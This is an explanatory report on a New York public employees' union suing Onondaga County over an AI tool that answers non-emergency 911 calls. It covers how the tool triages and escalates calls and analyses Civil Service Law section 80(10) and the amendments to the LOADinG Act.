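# The Onondaga County dispatchers' lawsuit over AI answering non-emergency calls

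## The lawsuit and the 911 center behind it

In October 2026 the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), a union of state and local government workers in New York, sued Onondaga County over an artificial intelligence tool at the county's 911 center. The tool talks with people who call about non-emergencies, such as a barking dog or a badly parked car. Before the county introduced it, the center's employees handled these calls. CSEA wants the practice stopped, arguing that state law forbids public employers to transfer their employees' work to AI.

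Onondaga County is in central New York and includes the city of Syracuse. Its 911 center, formally the Onondaga County Department of Emergency Communications, serves nearly half a million people and about 100 police, fire and ambulance agencies. The AI tool comes from Prepared, a New York City company. Axon, which supplies police and military technology, has since bought Prepared.

### What the union asks for

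Moss reported for syracuse.com in *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls at N.Y. County 911* (2026) that the union wants to stop the county from using AI software to answer certain non-emergency calls. The police news site Officer ran his story on October 13. A day later, Police1 reported in *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls* (2026) that CSEA, which is suing on behalf of the county's dispatchers, contends that state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI software. Section 80(10) of New York's Civil Service Law fits this description because it bars using AI to displace public employees or take over their existing duties.

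According to press reports, the lawsuit concerns only the software that talks to callers itself. The county also uses Prepared's software to transcribe and summarize calls while an employee talks to the caller.

This account of what the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA) alleges and the order it seeks comes from those press reports, not the complaint. The union posted nothing about Onondaga County on its newswire between its releases of May 26 and October 22, 2026. Before the suit, county officials gave their reasons for the tool at county legislature meetings and through a spokesperson, Justin Sayles. No ruling or settlement had been reported by early December 2026.

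### Answering calls and sending help

A 911 center does two jobs that outsiders often confuse. A call-taker answers the phone, finds out what has happened and where, and enters it in the computer-aided dispatch system, which stores the record of each incident. A dispatcher then sends the police car, fire engine or ambulance. In some small centers one person does both jobs at once, but large centers usually have separate desks for them.

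According to Onondaga County's description of the handover, the new incident appears on the dispatcher's monitor, and the system recommends a crew based on which ones are on duty, free and nearby. Committees from the police, fire and medical services have decided in advance which kinds of incident come first. The dispatcher sends the closest police unit to a crime in progress, regardless of department, but an investigation after the fact waits for the department the caller prefers.

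The disputed tool does the routine part of a call-taker's job, but news reports refer to a dispatchers' union and a dispatchers' lawsuit. The center's job titles partly explain the confusion. The Onondaga County Department of Emergency Communications' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the latest published, lists 73 full-time "public safety dispatchers" and only 11 "public safety telecommunicators". Telecommunicators can be promoted to dispatcher, and four were in 2024. But dispatchers also take calls. The center gives a pin to any call-taker who talks a caller through childbirth before the ambulance arrives, and two of that year's recipients had the title of dispatcher.

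### Why routine calls reach a 911 center

Many routine calls come in on ten-digit lines, ordinary phone numbers that ring at the 911 center. Some are emergency numbers that predate the modern 911 system, and others are numbers that police and fire departments publish for non-emergencies. Someone who calls the Syracuse police with a question may therefore reach the county's 911 staff. In 2024, 47,091 calls reached the center through the Syracuse Police Department, more than through all other local agencies combined. WRVO (2026), a public radio station, described a typical case from neighboring Oneida County, which began using Prepared's technology in March 2026. A resident calls the local police to ask how to answer a traffic ticket, and a 911 operator has to handle the call.

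The department notes that people sometimes report emergencies on the ten-digit lines. These calls take longer to process because the center does not automatically receive the caller's number and location, as it does with a 911 call. Partly for that reason, staff answered ten-digit calls with the same priority as 911 calls in 2024.

The department counted 523,660 incoming calls that year:

| How the call came in | Calls in 2024 | Share |
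|---|---|---|
| 911 from a mobile phone | 340,579 | 65.0% |
| 911 from an internet phone line | 33,751 | 6.4% |
| 911 from a landline | 17,015 | 3.2% |
| Ten-digit line | 86,697 | 16.6% |
| Information line | 11,311 | 2.2% |
| Caller hung up before an answer | 34,307 | 6.6% |

A further 120,957 calls came in to the center's administrative staff, and the department lists those separately.

### A third of what?

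The usual figure for the work at stake, a third of the center's calls, comes from Julie Kolakowski Corn, the commissioner who runs the center. According to the Onondaga County Legislature's *Public Safety Committee Minutes* (2026) for April 21, she told legislators that non-emergency calls are "about a third of what we get a day" and that the county would move them to an AI bot. Her figure is a share of all calls on an average day, including emergencies.

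Corn's figure of a third is also a forecast. Corn was describing the mix of calls that reached the center while people still answered them, so the figure doesn't measure how many calls the tool now answers or how many it completes without handing the caller to a human.

Corn then said "about an average of 1,000 to 1,200 a day", and the minutes don't make clear whether she meant the non-emergency calls or all calls. Judging by the annual figures, she probably meant all of them. The 2024 total works out at about 1,430 calls a day, or about 1,230 on the narrower count the department uses to measure how fast it answers. If 1,000 to 1,200 were the non-emergency calls alone, they would make up at least 70 percent of the total, far more than a third.

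A third of the 2024 total is about 175,000 calls, reasonably close to the "almost 200,000" non-emergency calls a year that the center's leaders reported to the committee in June 2025. The ten-digit and information lines carried far fewer calls in 2024: 98,008, or under a fifth of the total. The rest presumably come from people who dial 911 about something routine, and perhaps from calls to the administrative staff. The county's plan allowed for the routine 911 calls. In Central Current's *Onondaga County begins using AI to translate, transcribe and summarize 911 calls*, a local news report from before the suit, Sayles explained that ten-digit calls would go directly to the bot. Staff would identify other non-emergencies "in the same way they are now" and transfer them.

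The department's annual report seems to mislabel a 2024 total of 391,345 as "operational non-emergency calls." That number is exactly the sum of the three 911 rows in the table above. Taken at face value, the label would mean that most of the center's traffic was non-emergency calls.

How much working time these calls take is unclear. A third of the calls may not be a third of the work, because a parking complaint and a cardiac arrest make very different demands on the person who answers.

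### The staff and their union

The center had 145 employees in 2024, of whom 20 worked part-time, and 15 vacant positions besides. It hired 26 people that year, a record, and lost 27. Eight employees answered more than 10,000 calls each, and the busiest answered 16,358. By the department's monthly count, staff picked up 87.4 percent of calls within ten seconds, against a goal of 90 percent. (Its list of the year's accomplishments gives 91 percent, for emergency calls.)

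In June 2025, the center's leaders expected a class of eight recruits that fall to fill every funded position. By October, Corn told the committee that the positions were full but that there were too few of them. Her department had compared its staffing with a national standard and concluded that it needed 17 more people, though she left open how many would be call-takers. The county can therefore describe the center as both fully staffed and short of staff, and the shortage became part of its argument for AI.

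CSEA represents public employees in many lines of work. Its 2026 releases also covered highway crews in the town of Aurora and probation officers in Erie County. Its branch at the Onondaga center is probably Local 834. Hurd's *Memorandum-Decision and Order*, a federal court ruling, used "CSEA" as shorthand for Onondaga Local 834 in a case that also involved the 911 center and a union contract.

A union of this kind bargains for a defined group of employees, called a bargaining unit. Under the Taylor Law, the New York statute on collective bargaining by public employees, the employer negotiates a contract with one union that sets pay and working conditions for everyone in the unit. The work those employees do is called unit work. Unions guard it closely because an employer that gives some of it to someone outside the unit has less reason to fill the next vacancy, so the unit can shrink without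 anyone being dismissed. The work usually goes to a contractor or another group of employees, but in Onondaga County it goes to software.

The Civil Service Law protects the center's employees in addition to their union contract. The center's leaders told the committee in June 2025 that all of its positions belong to the civil service, the system of public jobs that the law governs. According to press reports, CSEA based its suit on that law rather than on the contract.

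### From the first presentation to the suit

The county discussed the tool in public for more than a year before CSEA sued.

- June 17, 2025: Corn and her deputy, Dana Smith, told the Public Safety Committee that they had chosen Prepared. The Onondaga County Legislature's *Public Safety Committee Minutes* (2025) for that day describe three products: a transcription service that also summarizes and translates, a program that checks in real time whether call-takers have asked the right questions, and the call-answering tool. At the time, call-takers passed routine calls to a colleague on an information line. The tool would take that colleague's place in the chain. The center had committed about $90,000 of grant money for the year and expected to spend $250,000 to $300,000 the next.

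- October 21, 2025: Corn presented her 2026 budget. She said that the call-answering tool would take several months to build and that a publicity campaign would prepare residents for it. The Onondaga County Legislature's *Public Safety Committee Minutes* (2025) for this meeting contain two remarks that sit awkwardly together. Of the call-answering tool: "This is where a body is saved". Of the AI products in general: they "are not replacing human beings". The minutes are a clerk's summary, so the wording may not be exactly Corn's, and saving a body could mean moving an employee to other calls as easily as cutting a job.

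- Early 2026: Transcription and summaries came into use. Sayles told Central Current that the county would spend $350,000 on the technology that year and would consider renewing it annually. NCC News (2026) described these functions in the spring as the first phase of the rollout.

- April 21, 2026: Corn gave the committee the one-third figure. The committee's chair, Charles Garland, had asked what would keep emergency calls from going to an automated system by mistake. She answered that the center's own policies governed how it used AI, and that a committee of the county's public safety agencies had reviewed the system. Garland also wanted to know whether a planned expansion of the building meant more hiring. Corn would not discuss hiring that day, but said that the person who then answered non-emergency calls "will be freed up".

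- July 8, 2026: The county announced new AI tools for the center, according to CNY Signal's *Onondaga County to Enhance 911 Services with AI Tools* (2026). Advance Local's *Onondaga County launches AI tool to help 911 center dispatchers handle calls* presented the launch as help for the staff, and mentioned a second tool, still to come, with which callers could share live video of a scene. Corn had spoken of the call-answering tool in the future tense in April, so it probably began taking calls around this time or later in the summer.

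- October 13, 2026: Moss's report of the lawsuit appeared on Officer. By then the tool was answering some of the county's non-emergency calls.

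## How the AI call-answering tool works

The tool in the suit is the one Onondaga County bought from Prepared, since nothing else in the county's purchase answers calls by itself. According to the county legislature's minutes, Corn told legislators in April 2026 that the company was now also called Axon 911, and she referred to the tool as "non-emergency triage". The tool holds the whole conversation with the caller, in addition to sorting calls by urgency.

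Prepared first made software for school emergencies, then for 911 centers. By March 2026 its customers served more than 97 million people in 49 states, according to Oneida County (2026), which has its own contract with the company. Axon now markets Prepared's AI and Carbyne's cloud-based phone system as a single platform. Onondaga County plans to use both. In April 2026 the Public Safety Committee approved borrowing up to $4 million for a new phone system. Corn identified the system as Carbyne's and expected it to work well with the AI.

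### The tools that assist a call-taker

With most of what the county bought, a human stays on the call. The software that transcribes and summarizes calls also helps call-takers find the caller's location. Sayles told Central Current that call-takers would still take their own notes and a human would still write the messages to emergency crews. The center saves the recording, the notes and the AI transcript separately, and staff can edit only the notes, so anyone who doubts a transcript can check it against the recording.

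Translation is one of these assisting tools, though it has arrived more slowly. In June 2025, the center's leaders expected the AI to end the county's spending on translation services. Sayles later said the county would keep its contract with Voiance, whose live interpreters translate calls. In May 2026, NCC News still listed translation among the possible later phases.

The county also bought a quality-assurance program. The center loads it with the questions that call-takers should ask in each situation, and the program reminds them if they forget one. It can also flag calls that should go to a nurse or a crisis counselor. Before the county had the program, a staff member reviewed calls, and call-takers might not see the results for weeks or months. The version that Prepared announced in 2024 also grades each call as pass or fail, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Prepared announces End-to-End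 Assistive AI Platform for 911 response* (2024).

The quality-assurance program arguably takes over some employee work too, since a person used to do the reviewing, but the suit reportedly doesn't cover it. With the call-answering tool, no employee takes part in the call unless the software transfers it to one.

### Two routes to the tool

Under Sayles's plan, calls reach the tool directly from the ten-digit lines or by transfer from a call-taker who has answered a routine 911 call.

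The direct route is the bigger change. Onondaga County's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the older arrangement, in which a call-taker answered first and transferred callers who only wanted information to a colleague, sometimes with a wait on hold. So a trained person spoke to every caller before anyone treated the call as routine.

With direct routing, people who call the ten-digit lines speak to a human only if the tool escalates the call. Because people sometimes report emergencies on those lines, the risk of missing one is probably higher there than on 911, where a human assesses even routine calls first.

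One possible safeguard is to have staff monitor the line, as Oneida County employees still do for the non-emergency line that Prepared's assistant answers. The closest feature in the Onondaga presentations was an alert to supervisors about serious calls or a raised voice. The Onondaga County Legislature's minutes for June 2025 list this alert under the call-answering tool, but the examples, such as infant CPR and a change in a call-taker's tone, suggest it is for calls that a human is handling.

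### What happens during the conversation

County officials have given only an outline of the conversation, saying that the tool talks with the caller, sounds like a real person and follows up by text message. Most of the detail comes from the company, and each of its customers can set the tool up differently.

Prepared's guide *How AI Voice Assistants Help 911 Centers Triage Non-Emergency Calls* contrasts the company's assistant with phone menus that make callers press a number. Someone whose neighbor has played music for six hours has no obvious button to press. With the assistant, the caller explains the problem in ordinary words, and the software matches the explanation to an "intent", a type of request that the center has set up in advance, such as a noise complaint, a towed car or a lost pet.

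Voice assistants generally use a chain of programs. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, uses that text and the center's instructions to compose a reply. A speech synthesizer then speaks the reply, and the process repeats when the caller next speaks. Some newer systems instead use a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. Neither the county nor Prepared's guide specifies which design this tool uses. If it uses a chain, speech recognition errors carry into the later steps, because the language model works from the transcript and can't respond to a word missing from it.

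After the software classifies the caller's intent, it asks follow-up questions. The most important is usually where the problem is, since the center does not automatically get a location with a call to a ten-digit number. Prepared's software tries to find a real place that matches the address or business name the caller gives.

The tool may then deal with the request itself, send the caller to another department or hand the call to a call-taker. Corn told Onondaga County legislators in October 2025 that the tool could text people the right information and where to go, according to the legislature's minutes. According to Prepared's general description, the system also stores a summary that supervisors can review.

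Someone asking about a burn permit may need only a text message. Corn's examples, barking dogs and parking complaints, are harder because an officer or a dog warden may have to go out. A person or the software then has to create an incident in the computer-aided dispatch system. Prepared can fill in part of that record if the center has connected the two systems, but the company says many centers can start without a full connection. Onondaga officials did not explain this step when they presented the tool.

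Fairfax County, Virginia, limited its first live test to calls that needed no police, fire or medical response (Fairfax County, 2025). The company Prepared said the system was its own (Prepared, 2025).

### When the tool should hand over a call

Sayles said the tool would transfer a call to a human if the caller mentioned "key emergency words or scenarios". The center's leaders had earlier told legislators that an irate caller could also go back to a human. The county's public statements don't list the words or scenarios.

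Software can find a word such as "gun" by comparing the transcript with a list, but to recognize a scenario, it has to interpret what the caller describes. For example, "My roommate won't wake up" contains no alarming word, but the roommate may be dying. Centers using Prepared write their escalation rules in plain language for each intent, and the software applies them throughout the call, so it presumably interprets what callers say as well as checking for individual words.

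The company recommends transferring a call when the caller mentions injury, fire, weapons or violence, seems distressed or disoriented, or asks for a human. A center can add less obvious signals, such as a lost dog that has bitten someone. The tool should transfer the call immediately, without asking its remaining questions, and give the call-taker what the caller has already said.

Prepared describes a live demonstration in which a caller reported a downed power line that was neither sparking nor blocking traffic, then mentioned sparks and people walking toward it. The assistant transferred the call immediately. The demonstration shows how the assistant is meant to work, but a single call that a vendor chose to publicize is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary callers.

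Some systems also have triggers that don't depend on what the caller says. Motorola Solutions' rival product has them for long silences, long calls and repeat callers. Onondaga officials mentioned no such triggers in their presentations.

### An example: a noise complaint and a gun

Suppose a man calls a police department's non-emergency number at 11 p.m. about a loud party next door. (The call is invented, and the tool's behavior follows Prepared's general description.) His call goes straight to the tool, which greets him, classifies the call as a noise complaint, and asks for the address and then how long the noise has been going on. He says it started around nine, and that when he went over to complain, one of the guests showed him a gun.

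As soon as the caller mentions the gun, the tool should skip its remaining questions and transfer him to a call-taker. A weapon is on Prepared's list of reasons to transfer, and a center can also set the tool to transfer noise complaints that involve a confrontation. The call-taker sees the address and a summary, and can then ask where the guest with the gun is and whether anyone is hurt, and enter an incident for the dispatcher.

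This could go wrong at several points:

- The music drowns out the word "gun", and speech recognition leaves it out. The rest of the sentence still describes a confrontation, so a rule about scenarios might catch it where a list of words would not.
- The man never says "gun". He says that the guest lifted his shirt to show what he was carrying, and the language model doesn't work out what that means.
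- The center wrote a rule about weapons for other types of call and forgot to include it for noise complaints.
- The tool transfers the call, but every call-taker is busy, and the man hangs up while he waits.
- He sees the gun only after the first call has ended. He calls back, and the tool treats the second call as a duplicate noise complaint.

If the tool misses the gun, it asks its next question and records a noise complaint. The police may give the call low priority and arrive without knowing about the weapon. If the tool transfers the call but the man hangs up, the center at least has the address, because he gave it early. If he had mentioned the gun in his first sentence, the call-taker would still have had to ask for the address.

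The center can make missed emergencies less likely by writing broader transfer rules, but the tool will then transfer more calls that don't need a human. For example, it might send a complaint about a neighbor's nail gun to a call-taker. Each unnecessary transfer uses some of the staff time that the county wants to save.

### Rollout and cost

The center was testing all of the products by October 2025. It introduced the assisting tools in early 2026 and the call-answering tool sometime between late April and October. The exact date is unclear because Advance Local described the July launch as a tool that helps dispatchers handle calls, which could mean either an assisting tool or the call-answering tool.

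Corn allowed months for building the tool. Because Prepared already sold the software, much of the work was probably done locally and involved choosing which calls the tool should take and writing and testing the escalation rules. Prepared advises centers to begin with a few common types of call and expand after reviewing the results. Onondaga County may have followed that advice, which would fit press reports that the tool answers only some non-emergency calls. Oneida County said its preparation was shorter, taking several weeks, even though it launched a texting and live video system on the same day as its AI assistant.

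The county committed about $90,000 in 2025 and $350,000 for 2026 to the entire AI package, and officials gave no separate price for the call-answering tool. The 2026 amount is at least $50,000 more than the center's leaders had forecast. If a court stopped only the call-answering tool, the county would still have the assisting products, and its bill might not fall by much. The $4 million for the phone system is a separate expense.

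### Whether callers know they are speaking to AI

It is unclear whether the tool tells callers that it is AI. The center's leaders twice praised it to legislators in 2025 for sounding human, but neither those remarks nor the publicity campaign Corn planned shows what callers hear at the start of a call. Prepared lets each center choose the assistant's name, greeting and script, so the county can decide whether the tool introduces itself as AI.

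Other counties have at least announced their tools. Oneida County said on the day of its launch that people who called a police department's administrative line would reach "an AI-powered assistant". Fairfax County published a notice on the day of its first test. But an announcement helps only the residents who see it, and people who rarely call the police have little reason to remember it. Disclosing the AI in the greeting would inform every caller who understands the language.

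Seattle's fire department had used AI from the Danish company Corti to analyze residents' 911 medical calls for more than two years without their knowledge, according to Beekman (2026) in *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls*. The Seattle system prompts human dispatchers, so those callers were still speaking to a person. In Onondaga County, callers who don't know about the tool could mistake the software for an employee.

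Telling callers that the tool is an AI also affects whether they reach a person. Prepared recommends that the tool transfer anyone who asks for a human, but callers who think they are already talking to one are unlikely to ask.

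## The New York law on AI and public employees' work

Section 80(10) of the Civil Service Law contains New York's restriction on giving county employees' work to AI. It comes from the LOADinG Act of 2024 (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), which covered only state agencies and dealt mostly with how they should test and supervise software. The legislature has since amended the act three times, removing most of the rules on testing and supervision and extending the job protections to nearly every public employer in the state.

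The rest of section 80 is about layoffs. The New York State Senate's *Suspension or demotion upon the abolition or reduction of positions* (2025), an online copy of the section, shows that when a government abolishes positions, the employees with the least seniority lose theirs first. An employee who loses a position this way can often take the job of a junior colleague in the next lower title. The section's term for this is "displacement", so the word already had a technical meaning there before the legislature added a subdivision about AI.

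The section has two subdivisions numbered 10. The one unrelated to AI preserves any union contract that gives employees greater rights than section 80 does.

### The wording of section 80(10)

The current wording comes from New York State Senate bill S8831, *An Act to amend the state technology law, the education law* (2026). The subdivision has three lettered paragraphs.

Under paragraph (a), an employer's use of AI must not affect "the existing rights of employees" under an existing contract, the relationships among unions, or the bargaining relationship between a union and the employer. A county couldn't, for example, treat new software as a reason to ignore a staffing clause in its current contract or to stop bargaining with the union.

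Under paragraph (b)(i), the use of AI must not result in an employee's "discharge, displacement or loss of position", or in partial displacement, such as a cut in "the hours of non-overtime work, wages, or employment benefits". If software takes over some calls and a county then reduces a call-taker's regular week from 40 hours to 32, that is a partial displacement, even though the call-taker still has a job. A call-taker who loses only overtime has a weaker claim, because the example leaves out overtime hours. The union could answer that less overtime means lower wages, which the example does include. The same clause forbids the "impairment" of existing contracts, which overlaps with paragraph (a).

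Under paragraph (b)(ii), the use of AI must not result in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" of a listed public employer to an AI system. The word "or" joins this clause to (b)(i), which covers discharge and displacement, so an employer can violate (b)(ii) without dismissing anyone or cutting anyone's pay. *New York's LOADinG Act*, a brief from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law, reads the clause the same way. The county's assurances that AI is not replacing people therefore bear more on (b)(i) than on (b)(ii), the clause that best matches the union's complaint.

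Paragraph (c) preserves the employment terms, civil service status and bargaining unit membership of "all existing employees". That phrase leaves it doubtful whether someone hired after the software arrives can rely on the paragraph. The paragraph also ungrammatically runs two sentences together, one forbidding AI to "alter" these things and the other declaring that they "shall be preserved and protected", though the meaning is clear enough. The error dates from the 2024 act, and each amendment copied it. Some parallel provisions for schools in the Education Law do separate the two sentences.

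Only paragraphs (b)(ii) and (c) list the employers they cover. The list now includes the state and its agencies, counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts and several kinds of special district. Paragraphs (a) and (b)(i) don't mention any employer.

The subdivision makes no exception for a shortage of staff, a trial period or a purchase the employer made before the law applied to it. It sets no penalty and does not specify who may enforce it.

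### Which software counts as AI

Section 80(10) has no definition of its own. It borrows one from section 103-e of the State Technology Law, which the legislature wrote for a different purpose. Section 103-e requires the state's technology office to keep a public inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use, and the definition tells agencies what to report. (Counties don't have to report anything to the inventory.)

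The New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* defines an "artificial intelligence system" as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system takes in information from machines or people, builds a model from it through automated analysis, and uses the model to work out options for information or action. The definition explicitly includes machine learning, large language models, natural language processing, computer vision and generative AI.

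It excludes "basic calculations", "basic automation" and "pre-recorded rule-based conditional logic response systems with predefined triggers". The last exclusion covers software that always gives the same set response to the same event, such as a phone menu that plays a recording about parking when the caller presses 2. It doesn't seem to cover software that uses a language model to work out what a caller wants, even if the center wrote the software's escalation rules in advance.

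A system must also be one that, when used, may "directly impact the public". Section 103-e explains this phrase as well. The system's use must "control, have a material impact on, or meaningfully influence the outcome" of activities that affect the public's safety, welfare or rights. The examples include:

- assessments of individuals, or decisions about them, in law enforcement, housing, employment, finance, education or health care
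- decisions about government benefits or child welfare
- "the functioning of emergency services or critical infrastructure"

The list is not exhaustive, and the word "may" means that no one has to prove the public was actually affected. The reference to emergency services is clearly relevant to a 911 center, though a question about a burn permit is not an emergency.

The job-protection law borrows its definition from an inventory. As a result, an AI system that took over an agency's internal filing could replace an employee completely and still fall outside section 80(10), because it might have no material effect on the public. The Manhattan Institute raises a less clear case, an AI drafting assistant whose user remains responsible for the final text. Under a narrow reading, the law doesn't cover the assistant because it makes no decisions, but the think tank expects cautious agencies to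 assume that the law applies.

### Four laws in fourteen months

New York numbers the laws it enacts each year as chapters. Four chapters produced the present rules:

| Law | Signed | Job protections | Impact assessments and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 674 of 2024, the original LOADinG Act | December 21, 2024 | State employees; existing and future duties | Required of state agencies after one year |
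| Chapter 96 of 2025 | February 14, 2025 | State employees; existing duties only; expiry in 2028 | Repealed |
| Chapter 711 of 2025 | December 19, 2025 | Parallel protections added for schools and public universities | Assessments required of all government agencies after one year, with human review as part of them |
| Chapter 86 of 2026 | February 13, 2026 | Counties and other local employers added | Repealed |

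Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblyman Steve Otis introduced the LOADinG Act in June 2023 to govern how state agencies used automated decisions. The bill had no job protections until Gonzalez added them on June 3, 2024, three days before both houses passed it.

The version they passed, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023), barred state agencies from using an automated system without "meaningful human review" to deliver public benefits or for anything with a material impact on a person's rights, safety or welfare. The reviewers had to understand the system's limitations and have the authority to overrule it. The agency also had to complete an impact assessment, testing the system for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and risks to public health or safety, and send the results to the governor and legislative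 leaders at least 30 days before putting the system into use. It had to publish the assessment and repeat it at least every two years. If the agency found that the system produced biased outcomes, it had to stop using it.

The original job protections also covered more kinds of software than today's. They applied to any "automated decision-making system", including software that only follows predefined rules. Section 103-e later excluded rule-based systems.

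None of these provisions took effect in that form. Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, which it did through a chapter amendment. This is a second bill that changes a law the governor has just signed, on terms she and legislative leaders agreed on privately beforehand. It lets a governor avoid vetoing a bill she partly dislikes. The practice is common. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hochul has amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, roughly twice her predecessor's rate. The public can read both bills but gets no account of the negotiations.

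Chapter 96, the first such amendment, repealed the impact assessments and the human-review requirement before either had applied to any agency. It replaced them with the AI inventory and a requirement that state agencies publish a list of the automated tools they use in personnel decisions such as hiring, pay and dismissal. The amendment moved the job protections, almost word for word, from the State Technology Law to section 80 of the Civil Service Law. It also brought them into force on July 1, rather than in December 2025 as the original act had provided.

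### Why the ban on transferring future duties disappeared

The 2024 act barred the transfer of existing duties and, in a separate clause, the "transfer of future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees". Chapter 96 deleted the future-duties clause, and no later amendment restored it. The New York State Senate's published text of the Assembly version shows the clause in brackets, which mark deleted words.

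The public record contains no stated reason for the deletion. *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI* (Justin, 2024) quotes the statement Hochul issued when she approved the original act. She wrote that "changes were necessary" and mentioned clearer disclosure rules and the protection of rights under existing union contracts, but the quoted passage doesn't mention future duties. According to the Manhattan Institute, the sponsor's memorandum for the amendment describes the changes as a way to streamline burdensome provisions on accountability and transparency, which doesn't explain why the amendment also removed a job protection.

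The future-duties clause was probably deleted as part of the governor's last-minute deal to sign the act. Bloomberg Government's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) reported that under this deal the worker protections would expire in 2028 and agencies would no longer have to test AI for harm to civil liberties. The bill that made those two changes also deleted the clause.

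A governor might understandably have objected to the clause on future duties. It covered work that did not exist yet, and the Manhattan Institute could find no obvious precedent for it in American public-sector labor law. It was also loosely drafted. Unlike the clause on existing duties, which forbade a transfer "to an automated decision-making system", it didn't specify where the duties would go. Read literally, it might have applied when an agency adopted new software and then gave the resulting work to a contractor.

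Without that clause, the words "existing" and "currently" limit the ban more sharply, so a public employer can give AI a task that its employees have never done. Call-takers in Onondaga County already answered routine calls, but the limit could matter if the county described part of the tool's work as going beyond what they did before.

### The second expansion and the second repeal

In June 2025 the legislature tried again to regulate the software itself. The bill passed the Senate 59 to 0 and the Assembly 143 to 2, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). Hochul signed it on December 19 as Chapter 711.

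The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law, the education law* (2025), the text of that law, required impact assessments from every "government agency" and defined the term to include counties. Agencies had to assess the tools they used "with continued and operational meaningful human review", and someone responsible for the review had to sign the assessment, but the law did not restore the earlier ban on using a system without such review. Agencies also had to publish a list of all their automated decision-making tools each year.

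These requirements were in a new Article 5 of the State Technology Law, which was due to take effect on December 19, 2026, a year after the signing. Article 5 covered software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions, which probably includes a tool that decides whether a caller needs a human. If so, Onondaga County would have had to test the tool for "public health or safety risks" and publish the results, except for anything it could justify withholding.

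Chapter 86, a chapter amendment like the one the year before, repealed Article 5 in February 2026, ten months before it would have taken effect. The county must now publish a list of any automated tools it uses in employment decisions, but only "to the extent feasible". The LOADinG Act therefore no longer requires the county to assess its call-answering tool or tell the public about it.

By contrast, Chapter 86 extended the job protections in section 80(10) to local governments. It also corrected a drafting error in the parallel provisions that Chapter 711 had added to the Education Law. The provisions for school districts had barred the transfer of duties from "employees of the state", apparently because the drafters had copied the wording from section 80(10). Chapter 86 replaced those words with the right employers. It also narrowed the software covered by section 80(10), removing the "automated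 decision-making tools" that the section had covered for a few weeks along with AI systems.

### When counties became covered

The union and the statute book seem to give different dates for when section 80(10) began to protect county employees. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a flyer for members, gives December 19, 2025, the day Hochul signed Chapter 711. The *2025 End of Session Report* (2025) from the New York State AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, gives the same date and describes Chapter 711 as preventing layoffs in county government, among other places.

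Chapter 711 did not extend section 80(10) to counties when Hochul signed it. The section's ban on transferring duties still protected only "employees of the state or any agency or public authority thereof", and the online copy of the code published on December 26, 2025 has the same words. Chapter 711 did include counties in its definition of "government agency", but that definition applied to Article 5, not to the job protections. The unions' description may have come from that definition.

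S8831 added the word "county" to section 80(10). The new wording of (b)(ii) protects the duties of employees of the state "or county, city, town, village" and the other listed bodies. The Assembly substituted S8831 for its own bill on the same subject, A9487, in January, and Hochul signed S8831 as Chapter 86 on February 13, 2026 (BillTrack50, *NY S08831*, 2026).

Most of S8831, including the part that adds counties, is also retroactive. Under the bill's last section, as the New York State Senate prints it, these parts take effect "on the same date and in the same manner as" the 2025 act, Chapter 711. That act took effect immediately, apart from Article 5, so the date is December 19, 2025. The previous year's chapter amendment used the same wording, which treats the correction as if it had been in the original law from the start.

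So CSEA's date is legally correct, though no enacted text supported it until eight weeks later. The flyer seems to have come out in January 2026, while S8831 was still pending, and its list of employers matches a definition in that bill almost word for word. The union was apparently describing the law as it expected it to read after the amendment.

The subdivision's clause on discharge and displacement arguably protected county employees even earlier, from July 1, 2025, when the subdivision first took effect. The clause has never mentioned an employer, and the rest of section 80 covers layoffs in counties as well as in state agencies. CSEA's flyer, however, describes the earlier law as protecting employees of state agencies and public authorities.

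The eight-week gap could matter to a county that moved work to AI in January 2026, because a court might hesitate to hold it to a rule that nobody could yet have read in the statute. The gap makes little difference in Onondaga County, where employees were still answering the calls on both December 19 and February 13, so the duties were "existing" whichever date a court used. The county had chosen the product before either date, but section 80(10) restricts the use of AI and its results, and the purchase alone did not transfer anyone's duties.

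### Expiry in 2028

Section 80(10) expires on July 1, 2028. Chapter 96 set that date for the original protections, and Chapter 86 provides that the later amendments, including the extension to counties, expire with them. The parallel protections in the Education Law end on the same day.

The legislature can extend the subdivision or make it permanent before then. If it does neither, the county will no longer face a statutory ban on transferring duties to AI, and any court order based only on section 80(10) would presumably lose its legal support. The union would still have its contract and its bargaining rights under the Taylor Law, neither of which depends on the LOADinG Act.

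## The union's case for stopping the tool

CSEA's main argument is that section 80(10) forbids a county to transfer existing duties to AI, and that Onondaga County did so by having software answer some of the routine calls its employees used to answer. The argument doesn't depend on anyone having lost a job.

The June 2025 minutes (Onondaga County, 2025) support the factual part of the union's case, so the county would struggle to argue that nobody answered non-emergency calls before the tool did.

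On the law, CSEA told its members much the same thing as it now tells the court. CSEA's *Protecting Workers from Artificial Intelligence*, a page on its website, lists the "transfer of existing duties" as something AI may not cause, separately from the displacement of employees. The union's January 2026 flyer has the same wording. (The web page leaves counties off its list of protected employers, probably by mistake, since both the flyer and the statute include them.)

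CSEA has not always described the law so broadly. Its summary of the legislative session, *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025), promised protection from "layoffs, terminations, or reductions in hours/salary" and did not mention duties. The county could quote this to suggest that even the union thought the bill was about jobs. A summary for members can't change the statute's wording, but the union gave the ban on transferring duties less attention than the ban on displacement when it was lobbying for both.

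### Why a union would defend duties as well as jobs

Only the legal claim in this section comes from reports of the Onondaga suit. The other arguments are ones CSEA and other unions have made elsewhere, or inferences from how a 911 center works.

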